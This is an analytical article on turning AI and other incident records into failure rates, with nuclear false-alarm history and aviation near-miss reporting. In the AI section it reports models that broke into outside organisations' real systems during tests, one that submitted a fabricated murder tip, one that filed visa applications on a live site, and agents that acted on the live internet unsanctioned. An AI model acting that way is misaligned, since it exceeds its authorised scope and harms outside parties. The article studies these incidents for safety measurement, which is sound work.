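# Accident and near-miss records as evidence for how often AI systems fail

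## What an incident record contains and how it becomes a rate

Airlines, nuclear power stations, hospitals and armed forces keep records of what goes wrong, including the many incidents that cause no harm. Safety analysts use these records to estimate the chance of a serious accident, which they can seldom observe directly. Their basic calculation is the incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Similar records now exist for artificial intelligence (AI). Some draw on news reports, and in 2026 the largest AI developers published incidents they had found in their own logs.

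A count of disclosures alone reveals little about how often AI models fail. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real computer systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest dated from April and that the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic had started looking two days after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed a break-in by its own models. By late September, the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to sources who spoke to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A plot of disclosures by month would climb steeply from July whether the models had become more dangerous over the summer, the companies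 had run more of them, or people had begun to look.

### Six terms and a kitchen

Suppose six tenants share a kitchen. One leaves a pan of oil on the heat, the oil catches fire, and the fire ruins the cupboards. That is an *accident*, an unintended event that causes harm or damage. If another tenant walks in while the oil is only smoking and turns off the cooker, that is a *near miss*, an unintended event that could have caused harm or damage but did not, because of a safeguard or luck.

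A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that was not there, as when steam from a kettle sets off a smoke detector. It usually wastes only a minute of someone's time. It counts as a near miss only if acting on it could have caused harm, for instance if tenants rush down an icy fire escape.

A *precursor* is an event that completes some, but not all, of the steps leading to a defined accident, so someone has to define the accident first. For a fire that spreads beyond the cooker, the steps might be that oil is on the heat, the room is empty, the oil ignites and nobody smothers it. The smoking pan incident included the first two steps. Many near misses are also precursors, but a precursor is always defined in relation to a particular accident, which is why analysts can use it in calculations.

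An *incident* is whatever a given reporting scheme counts. For example, one landlord might ask tenants to log every pan left on the heat in an empty room, while another asks them to log every time the smoke detector sounds. The second landlord's log will include alarms set off by kettle steam and omit any pan that a housemate reached before the detector went off. Both landlords can truthfully report a number of incidents per year, but the two numbers measure largely different events.

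*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, such as flight hours for aircraft, miles for cars, or runs for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step computer tasks without a person directing each step). For kitchen fires, it is the number of meals cooked. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". By that definition, meals fried in oil would be a better unit if anyone had counted them, because a tenant who eats mostly salad adds meals to the total but hardly any chance of a fire. Mengesha and colleagues have analysts make such choices explicit before they count anything, by filling in a template that specifies the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the event to be counted and the period.

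### From the event to the published record

On 18 July 2026, during a test, a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a made-up tip. This was a near miss because the site's spam filter stopped the message before any homicide investigator saw it. According to the police, as reported in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and notified them on 7 October. The public learned of it on 9 October, 83 days after the event.

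Five things had to happen for this tip to enter the public record, and events can drop out at each step. The event occurred, and somebody detected it, in this case by going back through transcripts (the stored logs of what a model wrote and did in each run). Whoever found it reported it to others, somebody classified it as the kind of event that counts, and somebody published it.

Classification probably determined whether this incident was counted. Anthropic first searched for cases about as severe as the July break-ins and found none. It then broadened the search to milder cases, in which a model had interacted with real websites in ways that nobody intended. An invented tip that a spam filter caught is hardly as severe as a break-in, but it fits the broader rule well.

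Counting incidents also requires a rule for what counts as one incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a Claude model that was supposed to fill out a practice form and instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. This could be recorded as one incident or as 20. Similarly, Anthropic's three break-ins involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company.

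Incidents take time to be published, and the entries often contain little detail. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The ledger held 59 cases at the end of October 2026, and IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from first action to disclosure as 70 days. A chart of incidents by event date will therefore nearly always show a drop in the latest months, because incidents from those months are not yet public. The true delay is likely longer than 70 days, since the ledger cannot include cases that are still undisclosed.

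Hoefer wants the incident report to be a factual record that everyone can work from. Only 24% of the disclosures in Manifold's ledger fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. A missing version is a serious gap when calculating a rate, because nobody can tell which system's activity to divide by.

### Why a count can double while the rate falls

The steps from event to publication fit into one line of arithmetic:

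expected count = true rate × exposure × detection probability × reporting probability

The true rate is the number of incidents that actually happen per unit of exposure. The detection probability is the chance that the people looking for incidents notice a given one. The reporting probability is the chance that a noticed incident gets through reporting, classification and publication. "Expected" means the average over many repetitions, since any single year will be somewhat above or below it.

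In the kitchen example, the landlord counts pans left on the heat with nobody in the room. In the second year, the tenants cook twice as many meals and are more careful. They have also started checking the cooker whenever they pass, and are less embarrassed to write in the logbook.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meals cooked (exposure) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| True rate per 1,000 meals | 20 | 10 |
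| Incidents that happened | 20 | 20 |
| Detection probability | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reporting probability | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expected entries in the logbook | 4 | 8 |

The number of logbook entries doubles although the true rate has halved. Dividing by exposure, here the number of meals, helps, but the landlord still sees no improvement, because four entries in 1,000 meals in the first year and eight in 2,000 in the second give the same recorded rate.

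If the two probabilities stay the same from one year to the next, they cancel, and the recorded rate changes by the same proportion as the true rate, so the trend can be measured without knowing either probability. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute numbers, on the condition that the measurement protocol stays fixed. That condition was badly violated in 2026, when developers went from rarely searching old transcripts to searching them in bulk. The July search also missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth break-in among them. This raised the published count from three to four, although the fourth break-in happened in January 2026, before the other three.

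Exposure can mislead on its own, too. Mills's sources said that developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If five runs in a hundred go wrong, 400,000 runs produce 20,000 incidents, and the headline number sounds like a collapse of control when the rate may not have moved at all. (Five in a hundred could still be alarming, but that is an argument about the rate.)

Real data show the same pattern. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) links the increase to wider use. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations from those two years in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the database rose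 from 2 to 12. Using survey data, traffic data and figures from OpenAI, they estimated that these harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The database count grew sixfold and the estimated number of harmful conversations by two thirds, but the estimated rate of harm fell from 0.6 to 0.33 per conversation.

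That fall is uncertain because it depends on OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad replies from those tests, applied it to every other chatbot, and multiplied it by their exposure estimate to estimate harm. The falling rate is therefore in effect OpenAI's reported improvement, extended to the whole market. When they allowed for errors in their inputs, they gave a 59% probability that use grew while the rate fell and a 10% probability that both grew, and left the remaining 31% unclassifiable. More people received harmful replies in 2025 than in 2024, whether or not the rate fell.

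### The Poisson model

Four entries one year and eight the next could also be plain chance. The usual tool for judging this is the Poisson model, after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. It describes how many events turn up in a period if they occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. Where λ (lambda) is the expected count, the probability of seeing exactly k events is

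P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The standard deviation is the square root of the average, λ, so a kitchen with an expected count of 4 will mostly record between 0 and 8 entries a year. If nothing had changed between the two years, each of the twelve entries would be equally likely to fall in either year, and a split of eight to four or worse would come up about 39% of the time, so the landlord has learned almost nothing from the difference. An empty logbook should also be read with caution, because a kitchen with an expected count of 3 will record no entries in one year out of twenty.

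Chance is a poor explanation for a near-doubling when the counts are larger. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects cases of AI systems defying or deceiving their users, recorded 158 in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). At that scale, two months with the same expected count would typically differ by about 20, and these differ by 148. Something therefore changed, but the model doesn't show what. The Observatory depends largely on what users choose to post on X, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, and OpenAI's break-in made the news in July, which may well have made users more willing to post.

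These calculations assume that incidents are independent, and AI incidents often aren't. Anthropic's four break-ins consisted of seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner and with an internet connection that a configuration mistake had left open. That mistake made all of the incidents more likely, so treating the seven runs as independent overstates how much anyone knows. If incidents always arrived in batches of four, the standard deviation of the count would be twice what the Poisson formula gives, and many apparent trends would be indistinguishable from chance.

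The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. BTW Media objects that dividing three incidents by 141,006 runs to get a failure rate of 0.002% would give false precision, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date. That seems right, although a mixture of safer and riskier runs can still produce a count that roughly follows Poisson's formula. The average would then apply only to that mixture of runs. Even if every assumption held, a count of three would be compatible with an expected count anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8.

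The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed both the number of incidents and the number of runs when it reported its own incident. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to KRDO. That rate of 8% is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 runs. Most of the Institute's cases involved Mythos 5, a Claude model, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to one developer's models being safer. The Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which access was possible.

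### Severity needs its own column

An incident count gives a singed pan the same weight as a burnt-down house, so the total mostly reflects mild events, which are usually far more common than grave ones. The tens of thousands of cases that Mills describes include both failed and successful attempts to get around restrictions, and most had caused no known real-world harm. Widening a search lowers the average severity further. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic judged the cases it published in October less severe than some of its earlier ones, with "minimal real-world impact". If the company's own judgement is right, the October report raised the number of known incidents while lowering their average severity.

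Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give the formal reason for keeping the two apart. They write the expected loss from a decision by an automated system as

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

If a tenant forgets a pan at one meal in a hundred, one forgotten pan in fifty does damage, and the damage averages £500, the expected loss is 10 pence per meal. If the same kitchen and tenants were above a workshop full of timber, where a fire costs £50,000 on average, the expected loss would be £10 per meal, but the logbooks would look identical. Safeguards such as the spam filter in Philadelphia reduce the middle factor, the chance that a failure does damage. A record that lumps failures together with harms hides whether those safeguards are working.

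Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. From that loss they infer a failure probability of about 0.98 for the deployment. The inference is invalid because it treats one loss as if it were an average over many deployments, and a single disaster is compatible with a failure probability of one in a thousand. The case does show the problem with a list of software incidents that omits severity, where Knight Capital counts the same as an update that someone rolled back within hours.

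Severity is harder to record for near misses because, by definition, they cause no harm. The useful entry is an estimate of the harm that could have happened, which takes judgement. The invented tip in Philadelphia did no damage, but if it had got past the filter, it might have wasted ten minutes of a detective's time or led murder investigators to pursue someone who happened to fit the description.

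## How nuclear false alarms and weapons accidents were documented

The harm that could have happened is hardest to judge for nuclear weapons, because the worst outcome, an accidental nuclear war, has never happened. As far as anyone outside government knows, no state has fired a nuclear weapon by mistake and no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. The record consists of false alarms and less severe accidents, and most of it comes from American documents that stayed secret for years or decades.

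### Seven conferences a day

By 1980 the United States watched for a Soviet attack with satellites that detected the heat of a missile's engine and radars that tracked the missile itself. The data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its standby site in Maryland. These three posts also received some of the satellite and radar data directly, so their officers could use it to check NORAD's figures.

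When anything unusual appeared, the four posts conferred. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared their data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president. The second level turned into the third at once if NORAD's confidence in an attack was medium or high, according to a notification chart held by the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that gets government files declassified.

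Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater were senators, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked them to investigate the alarms of June 1980. They obtained these counts:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

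The posts conferred about seven times a day, with roughly one threat assessment conference for every thousand display conferences. Real objects triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a falling rocket stage appeared on radar as a missile from a submarine. William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, took the call at four in the morning. He later said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) noted that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

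In the first half of 1980, the posts held conferences on possible threats at nearly twice the 1979 rate. That increase is too large to be chance if the conferences were independent, and Hart and Goldwater did not explain it. The number of routine conferences rose even faster, but the posts also held these when engineers moved or reset a sensor, so some of them reflect maintenance.

The table leaves out false attack warnings that came from a computer or communications link rather than a sensor, which was the kind of failure that prompted the inquiry. NORAD's spokesmen thought these happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

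Two years earlier, Carter had received a very different number. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, without defining a false alarm. One was presumably that of 5 October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland registered the moon as dozens of missiles, as Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts. Seven in eighteen years and 78 in one year can both be correct, because they must rest on different definitions of an alarm.

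### The test data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. The data came from a computer test simulating one, but NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real. They began alerting the forces, and the officer in charge at the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference.

Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that their direct data did not match the display. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites were working normally and had seen no launches, and the radars had detected nothing. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9,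 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight.

By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. He found the episode reassuring overall and wrote that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had ruled out a repeat.

The day after NORAD's 1979 false alarm, defence officials told reporters that the alert was "deemed insufficiently urgent" to notify top officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). Reporters also heard that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow reached the live display and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce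 the failure. Popular accounts, including PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, still repeat the wrong-tape explanation.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter on 14 November that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by the press report that nobody had told America's leaders about it at the time.

### The chip of June 1980

The next failures, which had a different cause, began on 28 May 1980. SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds and the standby site in Maryland showed 9,000, but nobody acted. Brown wrote to Carter about that incident and the two that followed it in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

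At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. In under two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD told SAC it had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly all landed.

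The sensors had detected nothing, the displayed numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks. Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that staff at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless raised the conference to a threat assessment, which Hart and Goldwater explain as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Raising the conference level also triggered the Pacific Command's standard procedure for such conferences, and its airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

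On 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the false attack warning recurred. A program change that should have caught the error failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Investigators traced the alarms to a 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its officers never saw what NORAD was sending. The explanation is convincing for the counts of 200 and 2,020 missiles, but stray 2s cannot turn zeros into 9,000, or into the six missiles that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

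The sources disagree even on the number of serious alarms. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June. Odom's White House note from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the response below that level, as does Brown's report. The GAO was probably wrong, since the other two accounts were written within a day or so of the event.

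Brown wrote to Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and wanted to fix it "with a minimum of publicity". The *Washington Post* had already reported the first alarm on 6 June, and the Senate committee asked for its inquiry two weeks later. The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm until 2012.

### A Soviet satellite and a Norwegian rocket

No documents comparable to Brown's reports have come out of Moscow. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight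 reflected from high clouds.

Petrov's job was to report, and people above him would make any decision to launch. The story became public only in the 1990s, when a retired Soviet general, Yuri Votintsev, described it. In 1999, Petrov told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he had left the operations log blank during the alarm because he was holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and that investigators had reprimanded him for it. The log would have been the most valuable record of the night.

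The Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 became public within a day because President Boris Yeltsin talked about it. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who saw something that resembled the start of an American attack. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) recounts that Yeltsin reported activating his mobile nuclear command system. The crews kept tracking the rocket until it was clear it would land well outside Russia.

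The evidence for how far the alarm went is largely Yeltsin's own word. He was two months into an unpopular war in Chechnya and had good reason to want to look in command. A false alarm certainly occurred, but it is much less clear whether Yeltsin ever came close to considering a launch.

### Thirty-two weapons accidents

Weapons accidents have a separate record. Around 1981 the Pentagon released short accounts of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of the Pentagon, reprinted these accounts with its own notes in brackets.

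The Pentagon counted an unexpected event involving a nuclear weapon or component as an accident if it led to an explosion (nuclear or conventional), a fire, radioactive contamination, or the loss or theft of a weapon. It also counted any public hazard, "actual or implied", and an unauthorised launch that could risk war. An implied hazard need not hurt anyone, so the definition can include near misses. It leaves out warning failures.

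The official account of the accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961 shows how little such records may reveal. A B-52 bomber broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The account records that one bomb came down by parachute with little damage, that the other broke apart on impact, and that five of the eight crew survived, but it does not describe how the bombs' safety devices performed.

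The physicist Ralph Lapp claimed in 1962 that five of six safety devices failed at Goldsboro. Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, corrected him in a secret memo in 1969. Jones counted four devices, three of which gave no protection, and concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The *Guardian* published the memo in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it. Goldsboro was an accident because three men died. It was also a precursor to a nuclear explosion, but a reader of the official list could not have known how many of the steps toward an explosion were complete.

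Only two of the 32 accidents scattered nuclear material widely, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968. Partly because of these accidents, the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air in 1968. Only one of the 32 happened after that year, a missile explosion in Arkansas in 1980. The list has no flight hours or other measure of exposure, so it cannot show how much safer each remaining operation became.

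Some of the list's entries are misleading. According to the December 1965 entry, an aircraft carrying a hydrogen bomb rolled off a carrier more than 500 miles from land. Researchers found in 1989 that the carrier had been about 80 miles from a Japanese island chain. Schlosser obtained a Sandia study that counted about 1,200 weapons involved in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and early 1968. Most of those were probably minor, but someone at the Pentagon had to decide which were serious enough to list. The list also stops in 1980, so it omits the Air Force's mistaken flight of nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007.

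### October 1962

The best-known cluster of close calls happened during the Cuban missile crisis, when American forces were on high alert. Much of what is public about the American incidents comes from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), for which the political scientist Scott Sagan examined declassified military histories.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills, so they believed a war was starting. The base commander telephoned Duluth, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop the planes.

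On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane returning from the North Pole strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which their pilots were physically able to fire. The next day, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the alarm was false only when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. When test data was again mistaken for a real attack in 1979, hardly anyone outside the military knew about the 1962 incident.

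### How close the close calls were

Official investigators described even the false warnings of June 1980 in different terms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war. The auditors wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible, because starting the alert bombers' engines could cause a crisis even if none of the bombers left for the Soviet Union.

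Sagan worried less about what happened in June than about a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, which might have led nervous officers to launch the bombers. He also thought officials who blamed a chip or a tape were avoiding the question of why the system let such faults through. Patricia Lewis and colleagues reached a similar view in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study for Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. They collected 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, and found that individual judgement, often against the rules, had repeatedly prevented their use.

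The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) that prudence and working safeguards, rather than luck, explain why none of the known episodes ended in nuclear use. An article in Warrior Maven similarly calls the claims about NORAD's alarms "greatly exaggerated", pointing out that nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference. Both sides of this debate mostly accept the same events but disagree about how many steps remained before a launch and how reliably people would have refused to take them.

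Sceptics argue that Petrov was one of several checks against a mistaken launch. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system, and the Soviet radars would have shown nothing. This is plausible, but any government would have reason to say it. American documents show that officers at several posts independently rejected the June warnings, but no such evidence is public for the officers above Petrov. His alarm was a near miss because acting on it could have started a war, but how close it came to causing one is unknown.

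The case of Vasily Arkhipov may have been far worse because fewer people could have prevented a launch. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, said that the captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, talked him out of it. Orlov's account became widely known in 2002, four years after Arkhipov died. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same group, disputed it. If Orlov was right, this was probably the closest call on record, but that conclusion depends heavily on his memory of an argument forty years earlier.

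The dispute over Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, is about what Soviet leaders believed. The National Security Archive (2013) counted at least four new components in that year's exercise. General Leonard Perroots, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, recalled that American satellites or aircraft had photographed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany (quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*). American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war.

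A presidential advisory board wrote in 1990 that in 1983 the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", as reported in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Warsaw Pact archives to argue that the fear of an attack was much exaggerated. The arming of Soviet fighter aircraft is good evidence that some commanders took precautions, but weak evidence that anyone in Moscow was preparing to strike first.

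### Secrecy and late testimony

The advisory board's report became public in 2015, after the National Security Archive had tried for twelve years to get it released. During such delays, accounts of an incident may rely on people's memories, and people can misdate events that happened.

In 1996 Robert Gates, a former CIA director, published one of the most repeated stories of a nuclear false alarm. He had heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In Brzezinski's account, his military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the incident to 9 November 1979 and concluded that officials had misled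 the press about how high the alert went.

The November 1979 date for Brzezinski's story is probably wrong. Sagan writes that the November alarm started at 8:50 a.m., and the National Security Archive later put the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., and SAC's display went from 200 missiles to 2,020. Odom wrote afterwards that he had monitored the conference call that night and found it "eerie". If Brzezinski's story belongs to June, the officials who told reporters in November 1979 that nobody had notified the country's leaders may have been largely right.

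Secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries. Most of the false alarms on published lists are American, partly because the United States had newspapers that printed leaks, senators who could demand figures and a law that lets researchers request old files. A count of known alarms by country is therefore weak evidence of whose warning system was worse. Even the American record is less complete after the Senate inquiry. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command systems, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts.

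## How aviation, nuclear power and laboratories collect reports of near misses

Most of the nuclear false alarms became public years later, through leaks and declassified files. Three civilian fields in the United States have permanent systems for collecting reports of such events soon after they happen. Pilots may report their mistakes to NASA, nuclear power companies must report certain events to their regulator, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must report losses and releases to the government.

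| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Licensee event reports | Federal Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Aviation | Nuclear power | Laboratories |
| Who reports | Anyone involved in flying, by choice | The company that runs the reactor, by law | The laboratory, by law |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for protection | 60 days | At once, with a full form within 7 days |
| Protection | Confidentiality and a limited waiver of penalties | No immunity for the company, but it may not punish staff who raise concerns | The public does not learn which laboratory reported |
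| Who reads the reports | NASA's analysts | The regulator | Two government departments |
| What is published | A selection of anonymous reports | Nearly every report, with the plant's name | Yearly totals |
| Exposure figure | None attached to the reports | Hours each reactor ran | Numbers of registered laboratories and approved staff |

### Confessing to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

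The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked NASA to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives limited protection to pilots who report their own violations. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who inadvertently broke a rule and reported it within 10 days avoids a fine or suspension, provided the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached. ASRS therefore contains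 almost only reports of near misses and hazards, so nobody can use it to work out how many near misses occur for each accident.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event, so a close call reported by two pilots and a controller becomes one record. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then removes every identifying detail and destroys the original.

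Only some of the reports enter the public database, and analysts choose which ones to process in full. If a tenth of the published records mention fatigue, that share depends on the analysts' choices as well as on how often pilots are tired.

NASA also sends warnings to whoever can fix a problem. After a single report about Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marks pavement pilots might mistake for a taxiway. The report would have been just as useful if nobody knew how many other pilots had been confused.

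### Why 2.3 million reports do not give a rate

The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023. Airline accidents became much rarer over the same period, so the number of reports is not a measure of how dangerous flying is. The FAA warns users that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". It points out that nobody verifies most reports, that some people have never heard of the system, and that others report only events they consider severe.

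Reports to ASRS fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, presumably because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet and there were fewer flights. The rate of incidents per flight could also have risen or fallen, but the reports alone can't show this because they come with no count of flights. Other agencies count flights and flying hours, but dividing ASRS reports by those figures still wouldn't give the incident rate, because the probability that an incident gets reported is unknown.

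New ways of reporting can also change the count without a matching change in the number of mistakes. Air traffic controllers supplied about 1% of ASRS reports until the FAA introduced a separate reporting programme for them. Their share rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, and the number they sent directly to NASA later dropped well below its old level.

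Accidents seem to prompt people to report. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues, which found that accidents "Granger-cause" voluntary reports in US commercial aviation. This means that data on past accidents improve a forecast of the number of reports, compared with a forecast based on past reports alone. It does not prove that accidents cause reports. The obvious explanation is that a crash makes pilots more alert to similar events and more willing to write them down. A rise in reports after a crash is therefore poor evidence that flying has become more dangerous, because people have probably become more likely to report any given event.

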